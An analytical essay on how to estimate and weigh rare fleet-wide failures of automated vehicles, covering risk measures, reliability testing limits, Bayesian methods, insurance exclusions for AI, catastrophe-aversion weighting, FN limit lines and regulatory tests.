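Automation can raise such a limit. A faulty update to the 9,300-car fleet could harm people in and around thousands of cars at once. Blackouts can spread because one failure overloads the next part of the network. Tight coupling between machines is therefore a reason to suspect a heavy tail, even when every loss so far has been small.

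### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For example, an analyst can rank all possible years by their losses and average the losses in the worst 1%. In the two-fleet example, this measure shows the disaster, which the overall average does not.

| Deaths a year | Human-driven fleet | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all years | 5 | 2 |
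| Level exceeded in at most one year in 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | 10 | 23 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 12 | 101 |

The automated fleet looks better on the first two measures. The second, which banks call value at risk, doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold, and the shared failure happens in only one year in 100. Partly for this reason, bank regulators have replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in their rules for trading losses.

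Missing data remains a problem with expected shortfall. A year in the worst 1% occurs once a century on average, so a 50-year record may contain none. The figure of 101 comes from the assumed chance and size of the shared failure, and an analyst would have to estimate both for a real fleet.

### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. If several events must all happen, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, and all are unlikely, the engineer adds their probabilities.

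Suppose a fleet-wide disaster requires three things to go wrong:

- a software release contains a dangerous fault (20% a year)
- a trial on a few cars fails to reveal it (1 in 10)
- staff fail to stop the fleet in time (1 in 10).

The yearly chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. But a fault with a rare trigger is easy to miss in a trial and likely to strike without warning. If staff fail to stop half the faults the trial misses, the chance rises to 1%.

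A fault tree needs a complete list of causes, a probability for each, and an estimate of how they depend on one another, but the calculation doesn't reveal whether a cause is missing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers often derive such models from the design, so the models leave out mistakes in the design. One wrong probability can also invalidate an otherwise sound tree, as the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond did for the 737 MAX.

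*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model of a single car. The car moves between eight states, which depend on whether it is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and facing a hazard or not. It may crash if it overlooks a hazard or notices it late. The researchers used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars move between these states.

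Such a model can help a designer find which component contributes most to accidents, but it includes only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, and every hazard in it calls for braking. A car in the model can crash only if it faces a hazard, so the model leaves out a robotaxi that creates the danger itself by stopping in a freeway lane.

### Simulation that oversamples danger

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that dangerous events are so rare that counting ordinary miles takes too long, even in a simulator. They use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects the results for the change.

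Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of these cut-ins ends in a crash, for a rate of one crash per million miles. If the simulator makes sharp cut-ins 1,000 times as common, it will produce a crash about every 1,000 miles. The analyst counts each as a thousandth of a crash, which gives the correct rate with far less driving.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a test of an open-source driving program, Autoware.Universe. The researchers estimated that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate they used. The test also revealed failures that nobody had listed in advance, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. But a program that crashes about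 every 330 miles would soon fail an ordinary road test too, so the result is weak evidence that the method can measure crash rates as low as Waymo's.

The method needs a realistic model of traffic, and it cannot oversample a danger to which the model gives zero probability. These tests also put one automated car among simulated human drivers, so they cannot show what happens when many automated cars share a fault.

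### Scenarios and expert judgement

When no model exists, analysts can describe possible disasters and ask experts how likely and how costly each would be. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, tried this in 2025 with 65 scenarios for losses from AI. Its published list includes a "systemic failure of automated vehicles causing major loss event" (Lloyd's Market Association, 2026).

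The survey collected 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. Many found the questions hard to answer because they had no claims data and often did not know how their customers used AI. The Lloyd's Market Association analysed only the four scenarios with the most responses, which did not include the fleet-wide failure. In one of the four, a self-driving car injures a passenger, which respondents considered plausible but low in impact.

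In the passenger scenario, 27% of respondents considered the testing inadequate. The published percentages suggest that there were only 11 respondents, three of whom gave that answer, so the sample is very small for estimating a probability.

Experts also tend to be too sure of their answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, developed a method that checks for this by asking experts questions the analyst can already answer, then giving more weight to the estimates of those who do well. The method needs test questions similar to the real one, but few or none exist for fleet-wide disasters.

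### Why testing alone is not enough

For some critical aircraft systems, the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

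Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed faults from a program one by one. They estimated that the program would have met the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Software that makes decisions rarely but can be tested on them quickly is an exception. If a program makes one decision a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time is only about 16 months.

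Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They asked what a person should believe who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

so the odds of another t hours are only even. For a 90% chance of a billion hours without failure, the program would need 9 billion hours behind it.

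By this formula, Waymo's six fleet-years without a mass-casualty failure would give it a 3 in 8 chance of going ten more without one. Most people would be more optimistic, but they would have to base that on evidence other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence also supports only modest claims. For example, if a development method had succeeded in all ten of its earlier projects, and nothing else were known about it, it would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the next.

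Extremely reliable software may still exist. Airbus's fourth generation of jets has made more than 293 million flights, or about 600 million hours if flights averaged two hours. But most of that evidence became available only after the jets had entered passenger service.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier argument and still thought it was valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator, and the program that marks each result as right or wrong, could be trusted. They also complained that some people had cited their work to justify certifying software without giving any probability of failure. They thought calculating that probability was useful because it can show how little confidence the evidence supports.

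### Combine prior evidence with failure-free operation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a degree of belief based on earlier evidence and updates it as the system operates. The starting belief is the weak point, because the standard method requires the analyst to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which usually means adding assumptions that no evidence supports.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a more cautious version for driverless cars, called conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 0.1%. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the chance of failure is below a required limit p is at least

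θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the starting confidence that the chance is no higher than e.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to miles, but it also works for fleet-years. In this table, e is 0.1% a year and p is the 4% break-even probability from the two-fleet example.

| Starting confidence | Confidence after 6 disaster-free years | Disaster-free years needed for 95% |
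|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 74 |
| 80% | 84% | 40 |
| 90% | 92% | 19 |

Six years of operation add very little, so the answer depends mostly on the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than software that learns from data. The analyst would then check how many similar subsystems, verified the same way, later turned out to have dangerous faults.

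The operating record can also mislead when it lacks detail. A safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the analyst has to guess which kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even analysts who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

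Evidence also loses much of its value when conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting was easier, with adverse situations in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. The old record could be worth even less after a move from city streets to freeways.

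### Decide without a good estimate

All these methods can leave an analyst with a range too wide to use. Break-even analysis doesn't require a single estimate, because the analyst only has to ask whether anyone can defend a probability below the break-even value.

In the two-fleet example, automation prevents 4 deaths a year, so a disaster that kills L people would cancel that benefit if its yearly probability were 4/L.

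| Deaths in the disaster | Break-even probability | Disaster-free fleet-years needed to rule it out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 in 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 748 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | About 7,500 |

A record as long as Waymo's is enough only for disasters that kill about ten people. For larger disasters, the defence needs other evidence, such as the fault tree. With independent safeguards, the tree gave a 0.2% yearly chance of disaster, below the break-even probability for 1,000 deaths. When a rare trigger could defeat both the trial and the staff, the chance was 1%, which is acceptable for 100 deaths but not for 1,000.

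The decision then depends on whether staff also tend to miss the faults that go undetected in the trial. An operator can test this by planting harmless faults and timing the staff's response, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly.

If the size of the disaster is uncertain too, L should be the mean size rather than the median. Suppose shared failures kill at least 10 people and follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. The median disaster then kills about 18 people, but the mean is 60. An analyst who used the median would accept a disaster in up to 22% of years, although the break-even probability is below 7%.

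Sometimes the plausible range includes the break-even probability, as in the two-fleet example, where experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%. The operator may still be able to settle the comparison by limiting the size of the loss. If it could confine every shared failure to a quarter of the cars, L would fall from 100 to 25, and the break-even probability would rise to 16%, above all the experts' estimates.

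The 4 deaths prevented are also an estimate. Compared with attentive, sober drivers, the automated fleet prevented only 2, which halves every probability in the table. Doubling the fleet changes the result less than one might expect, because it doubles both the deaths prevented and the number of cars a fault can affect.

### How insurers treat many claims from one cause

Insurance depends on claims that are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If a tenth of the claims instead come from a fault that hits every customer at once, the average yearly payout stays the same, but about once in 1,000 years the insurer owes $10 billion.

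Insurers call this accumulation. They can cap the total a policy pays, treat all claims from one cause as a single event with a single limit, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. They can also exclude the cause from coverage, as some have begun to do for AI.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI were only a minor part of a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb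 one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers were asking regulators to let them use these forms, although it was too early to know how many would. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the concern with the example of a factory whose badly adjusted vision system approves an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims. These forms matter little for robotaxis, because general liability policies usually exclude vehicle accidents, which motor insurance covers.

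Reinsurers have the same concern. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). It advised reinsurers to limit their total exposure, according to The Royal Gazette. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

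Others think broad exclusions go too far. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover correlated losses too large for private insurers. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and the law caps their liability.

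When an insurance policy excludes a type of disaster, the exclusion is weak evidence that the disaster is likely, since insurers also exclude risks that they lack the data to price. The exclusion does not make the disaster less likely, and it leaves the operator to pay for the damage, or the victims if the operator goes bankrupt.

An analyst also cannot work out the chance of a catastrophe from insurance prices, because a premium reflects only losses up to the policy's limit. A policy that pays at most $5 million should cost the same whether a fleet-wide failure would cause $50 million or $5 billion of damage.

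## Weigh many small harms against one large one

Even perfect estimates may not settle a comparison. In the two-fleet example, every probability is known, but the exceedance curves cross. The human-driven fleet kills 5 people a year in separate crashes, while the automated fleet kills 1 a year that way and has a 1% yearly chance of killing 100 at once. To choose between them, an analyst needs a rule for how much one large loss counts against many small ones. Regulators and researchers have proposed several rules, which do not all rank these two fleets the same way.

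### Minimise expected harm

The simplest rule is to choose the system with the lower expected harm, which is the automated fleet, with 2 expected deaths a year against 5. The argument for this rule is that a death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die on the same day. People who don't know whether they would die in a separate crash or in a shared failure have good reason to prefer the automated fleet, because it gives them a lower chance of dying.

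Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this rule. Analysts multiply the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using a value of about $8 million, according to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016). At that value, the automated fleet's 3 fewer deaths a year are worth $24 million annually, with no deduction for half its expected deaths occurring together.

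Average deaths are a good basis for comparing the two fleets over a long enough period, even though a disaster either happens or doesn't. The automated fleet kills an average of 200 people per century. There is a 37% chance that it has no shared failure in that time and kills about 100, and a 26% chance that it has at least two and kills 300 or more. The human-driven fleet kills about 500 per century, and the automated fleet would exceed that total in only about one century in a hundred. The average is less useful to a mayor who will be in office for four years.

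A more serious objection is that the harm from a very large loss may grow faster than the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which three problems each cause 200 expected deaths. The first kills 200 people for certain, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Few would disagree about a loss of that size, but people dispute whether the same reasoning applies to an accident that kills 100.

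### Give large accidents extra weight

Catastrophe aversion can be expressed by counting an accident with N deaths as N^k. If k is 1, the formula gives expected harm. If k is above 1, one accident with 100 deaths outweighs 100 accidents with one death each.

The human-driven fleet scores 5 whatever the value of k, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The automated fleet scores

1 + 0.01 × 100^k

which is 3.5 when k is 1.2, reaches 5 when k is about 1.3, and is 101 when k is 2. At k = 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths.

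When k is above 1, the result also depends on fleet size. Suppose k is 1.25. The automated fleet then scores about 4.2 and passes. If both fleets grow tenfold and a shared failure then kills 1,000 people, the human-driven fleet scores 50 and the automated one 66, so the automated fleet fails. Ten separate automated fleets of the original size, with independent faults, would score 42 in total. A regulator who believes in catastrophe aversion therefore has a reason to limit how many cars run the same software, even if the average death toll stays the same.

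Supporters of a k above 1 point out that, besides killing people, a disaster can disrupt a whole city, overwhelm ambulances and hospitals, and destroy trust in the technology or its regulator. Some of its effects may also be irreversible. Critics usually reply that analysts should count these separate harms directly instead of inflating the number of deaths. Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) partly does this by modelling the direct personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society.

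To count side effects directly in the two-fleet example, suppose a shared failure blocks the streets and 20 more people die because ambulances can't reach them. Regulators then ban the fleet for five years, and people go back to driving themselves, which causes 3 more expected deaths a year, or 15 in total. The disaster now kills 135 people instead of 100, and the automated fleet's expected harm rises from 2 to 2.35 deaths a year. To cancel the fleet's advantage, the side effects would have to be as bad as 300 deaths on top of the original 100, or $2.4 billion at $8 million each. A failure that paralysed a large city for days might cost that much, but an analyst can debate that figure much more easily than whether k should be 1.2 or 1.4.

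Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, went further and argued that no function of N adequately models an accident's effect on society. One of their reasons was that accidents are signals about the future, and the strength of the signal need not depend on how many people died. The Wuhan outage supports their argument. Police reported no injuries, so the formula scores the outage zero for any positive k, but it led China to stop issuing permits to any robotaxi company.

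Analysts who count harms directly tend to leave out harms they can't assign a value to. Anyone who uses k to stand in for those harms should show the value of k at which the decision changes.

### What people choose when researchers ask

The belief that the public is catastrophe-averse dates back to at least 1975, when the NRC wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) noted that many government agencies give large accidents extra weight because of this belief, without evidence that the public wants them to.

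Most of the evidence suggests that people are not catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys and experiments in which people made choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with the greater chance of many deaths at once. Three results showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

In the 1984 work by Slovic and his colleagues, several hundred students chose between making single-death accidents rarer and making accidents with 300 deaths rarer. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, although the other option would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground in 1995. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger had people choose between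 road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many they killed. Their choices implied a k of about 0.84, at which the automated fleet would score 1.5 against 5.

The best-known contrary result is from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). They asked 118 people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with a separate 1-in-100 risk of death for each of the 100. Both options cause one expected death, but the separate risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. One hundred of the 118 chose the certain death. This result is uncertain because when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks.

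Catastrophe aversion seems to depend a great deal on context. Itaoka and colleagues found it in Japan for nuclear accidents, which people dread and can't control. Officials may also differ from the public. In one study, 22 senior French administrators showed strong aversion, although they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their jobs. In Carlsson and colleagues' Swedish study of road accidents, the public preferred preventing frequent single-death accidents to preventing rare large ones, while about 40% of administrators chose each option and 20% had no preference.

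The wording of the question can also reverse people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option when the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths.

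All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. They also measured what people prefer, which may differ from what they think is right. Yeo asked the moral question directly in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. In one case, a ship's captain can either rescue 45 of 50 people for certain or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. Participants could answer that the captain must take the safe option, must take the risky one, or may take either. The first answer was the least popular, both in this case and in a similar one about toxic gas. But about half of the 400 people recruited failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers.

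These results don't show that regulators should use a k below 1. One explanation is that people can't feel much difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, which is a poor reason to treat them as similar. People in Rheinberger's study gave another, that authorities should answer for repeated small accidents but that a rare large one is a random act. That reasoning would not apply to a company whose faulty update disabled a thousand cars. The surveys are good evidence against the claim that the public simply wants catastrophe aversion, but they did not cover fleets that fail together.

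### Limits on the exceedance curve

Safety regulators often draw a limit line on the same graph as the exceedance curve instead of choosing a weight. A system is intolerable if any part of its curve rises above the line.

The British figure comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on the risks around a group of industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers had judged those risks to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

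Extending a limit for one death toll to others requires choosing a slope, which is how steeply the allowed frequency falls as deaths rise. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, assumed that the allowed frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, N. That gives 0.01/N a year, or one accident in 10,000 years for 100 deaths. The Dutch line for hazardous sites is 0.001/N² a year, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*. It allows 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft calls the British kind of slope risk-neutral and the Dutch kind risk-averse.

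Neither line is enough by itself to decide whether a site is acceptable. Dutch authorities had to justify accepting a site whether it was above or below their line. Since January 2024, a new planning law has replaced this part of the assessment with zones around sites that show where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. In Britain, the now-withdrawn HSE guidance told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths, because recent research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight.

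Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. The results can be unreasonable because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Under the British line, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,900 years fails, with about 0.01 expected deaths a year. A second plant whose curve follows the line exactly from 1 to 1,000 deaths passes, although it has 0.075 expected deaths a year, about seven times as many.

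Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show the inconsistency with two systems and a limit of 1/N. One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and the other kills 100 once every 100 years, so each just touches its limit. If one operator runs both, the combined limit should be 2/N. But the combined curve reaches at most 55% of that limit, because the two systems touch their limits at different points. Combining two barely tolerable systems therefore makes them comfortably tolerable, although neither has changed. If the regulator keeps the limit at 1/N, the combined curve exceeds it by 10%.

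This is a practical problem for driverless cars because nobody has settled what counts as one system. It could be a city's robotaxis, a company's whole fleet or every car that uses the same software. An operator could stay within the limit in each of 20 cities but exceed a single limit for the whole country.

The table applies the rules to the two-fleet example. Regulators designed both lines for industrial sites, but the table extends them down to single deaths. TU Delft describes the rule in the last row, which comes from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences and adds three standard deviations to the average yearly deaths.

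| Rule | Human-driven fleet | Automated fleet | Better fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 2 | Automated |
| Weighted deaths, k = 1.2 | 5 | 3.5 | Automated |
| Weighted deaths, k = 2 | 5 | 101 | Human-driven |
| Multiple of the British line | 500 | 101 | Automated |
| Multiple of the Dutch line | 5,000 | 100,000 | Human-driven |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 12 | 32 | Human-driven |

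Both fleets exceed both lines, partly because a fleet that drives 500 million miles a year operates on a much larger scale than one chemical plant. The three rules that rank the human-driven fleet as better all give extra weight to large losses, but the automated fleet still ranks as better when that extra weight is small, such as k = 1.2.

Limits are still useful when nobody can estimate the average. An operator that doesn't know how often faults occur may still be able to show that no single fault can affect more than 50 cars.

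### Equal risks and large accidents

Fairness further complicates the choice. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

| How the risk falls | Person A's risk | Person B's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one person | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared equally, independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Shared equally, never both | 10% | 10% | 0% |
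| Shared equally, always both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If two people's risks of death are independent, the chance that both die is the product of their separate chances. For a fixed total risk, that product is zero when one person bears all of it and largest when both bear the same amount. Dividing the risk between them is fairer than leaving it all with one person, but it makes a double death possible. Anyone who always prefers the fairer option must therefore accept a higher chance of large accidents.

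Rheinberger and Treich point out that the proof assumes independence, and the last two rows show how much that matters. In the third row, a lottery decides which of the two people is in danger, so they face equal risk but can never both die. In the fourth row, one cause kills both or neither. A fleet that runs on a single piece of software is like the fourth row, because everyone faces the same risk and the same outcome.

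An operator can limit the size of an accident by trying new software on a few cars first. If the trials always take place in the same district, its residents bear all the early risk. Rotating the trials among districts shares that risk equally over time.

Some people would rather share the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four that must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. Each member has the same chance of dying however they divide themselves, but if they all fly together, nobody is left to grieve for the others. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

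### Who bears the harm

Reducing total harm can still leave some people worse off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls.

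Shared failures can hide such a shift. Suppose the human-driven fleet's 5 yearly deaths are 4 vehicle occupants and 1 pedestrian, and the automated fleet's 1 separate death a year is equally likely to be either. In a year without a shared failure, expected pedestrian deaths fall from 1 to 0.5. But if 70 of the 100 people who would die in a shared failure are pedestrians, the 1% yearly chance of one adds 0.7 expected pedestrian deaths a year. Expected pedestrian deaths then rise 20%, from 1 to 1.2 a year, while total expected deaths fall 60%. The crash record would not show the rise until a shared failure happened.

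Consent matters as well as numbers. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrians it passes haven't chosen to be exposed to its risks. Risk standards often reflect this difference. HSE suggested a maximum yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences suggested 1 in 10,000 for driving a car, which people choose and benefit from, and 1 in a million for living near a factory, which they may not choose or benefit from.

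However, limits on individual risk do little to prevent disasters. If a million people live where the automated fleet operates, a 1% yearly chance of a failure that kills 100 people adds an average yearly risk of one in a million to each person, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But that failure is 100 times as frequent as the British line for large accidents allows.

A strict rule that no group may be worse off also has drawbacks. It would reject a car that saved 900 lives because of 100 additional deaths, and it treats the present distribution of risk as fair, although human drivers already kill many people who are not in cars. A more workable approach is to report expected deaths for each group, including those from shared failures, and ask whether the operator could remove the increase at a reasonable cost. Lower speeds near schools might remove most of it.

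### The tests for automated vehicles

Regulators have mostly written their tests for automated vehicles in terms of average harm or the behaviour of a single car.

| Test | What it requires | What it does about fleet-wide loss |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's positive risk balance | Less harm than human driving | Counts it only if the analyst adds it to the average |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall | No separate limit |
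| EU rules of 2022 | An indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation | No separate limit |
| UN global regulation prepared for 2026 | A documented safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service | Can cover shared causes, but sets no number |
| China's draft standard of 2026 | Among other things, cars that can handle a lost connection by themselves | Addresses one shared cause |

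A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justified only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. Koopman and Widen agree that this condition is necessary but don't consider it sufficient. They warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, invalidating forecasts that treat failures as independent.

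The first part of the British test uses a careful human driver as its benchmark, which is stricter than using the average driver. But this benchmark doesn't help to judge a fault that affects a thousand cars at once, because a human driver has no equivalent. The second part covers road safety overall and could include fleet-wide failures if officials chose to estimate them.

At an average of 25 mph, the example's 500 million miles take 20 million hours, so the EU's indicative rate allows 2 deaths a year. The automated fleet has 2 expected deaths a year, half of them from the shared failure. A manufacturer that left out the shared failure would report half the allowed rate. The EU rate would also allow a fleet with no ordinary fatal crashes and a 2% yearly chance of killing 100 people, or a 0.2% yearly chance of killing 1,000.

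The UN and Chinese rules address the problem more directly because they deal with its causes. Older UN regulations already require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity and software updates, two of the ways a fault can reach many cars. China's draft standard deals with lost connections, the suspected cause in Wuhan, but a car could meet it and still receive the same faulty update as the rest of its fleet. None of the five tests limits how many people one failure may kill or how many cars it may reach.

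### China's permit freeze

China's suspension of new permits after the Wuhan outage pushed down the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. China was responding to new evidence about shared failures, not to the average crash rate.

The freeze makes sense as a response to the risk of a rare, catastrophic failure. It limited the size of the next failure by stopping fleets from growing, while leaving most existing services in operation. But regulators did not publish a calculation, and they may have been as worried about blocked roads and public anger as about deaths.

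A rough estimate suggests that the freeze directly led to few additional deaths. If it kept 5,000 robotaxis off the road for three months, and each would have driven as far as a Waymo does, together they would have driven about 68 million miles. If automation prevents 4 deaths in separate crashes per 500 million miles, as in the two-fleet example, the freeze led to about 0.5 additional deaths. It would have been worthwhile if the review lowered the chance of a failure that kills 100 people by about half a percentage point, even for a single year.

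The freeze was less well targeted in which companies it covered, because it treated operators with separate software as if they shared Baidu's fault. It may also have discouraged the variety of suppliers that keeps one fault from stopping every robotaxi in a city. Without a public explanation of what failed in Wuhan, outsiders can't tell whether the review reduced the risk.

### The cost of delay

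Delaying a system that is safer on average causes deaths, and the number grows with the size of the fleet that people would otherwise be using. In the two-fleet example, each year of delay causes 3 expected deaths. If the delay halves the yearly chance of a shared failure, from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents half an expected death in every later year, so each year of delay takes six years to offset. If the yearly chance starts at 6%, the automated fleet would kill more people than it saves on average, so delaying it saves lives from the start.

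Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove a tenth of those miles with the same rates as the automated fleet, and the size of a shared failure grew in proportion, they would save about 1,900 expected lives a year. Kalra and Groves made this kind of argument at RAND in 2017. They compared allowing automated cars once the cars were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect, and found that waiting could lead to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades.

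That estimate depends on millions of cars being ready to replace human drivers. Waymo's 4,488 cars drive about half as far in a year as the fleet in the example, so at the same invented rates, pausing them all for a year would lead to one or two additional deaths. A pause now would lead to many more if it also delayed the point at which automated cars do a large share of all driving. It might, because companies learn from operating their cars and need revenue to build more. But a disaster resulting from hurried expansion could cause the same delay.

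Koopman and Widen object to the moral side of the argument. If companies release cars before they are safer on average than human drivers, people on the road today bear extra risk for the sake of a later, uncertain benefit to others. They cite the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, after far fewer miles than human drivers travel, on average, for each death they cause. The objection is much weaker for cars that already injure fewer people than human drivers do, because both delaying and releasing those cars expose someone to harm.

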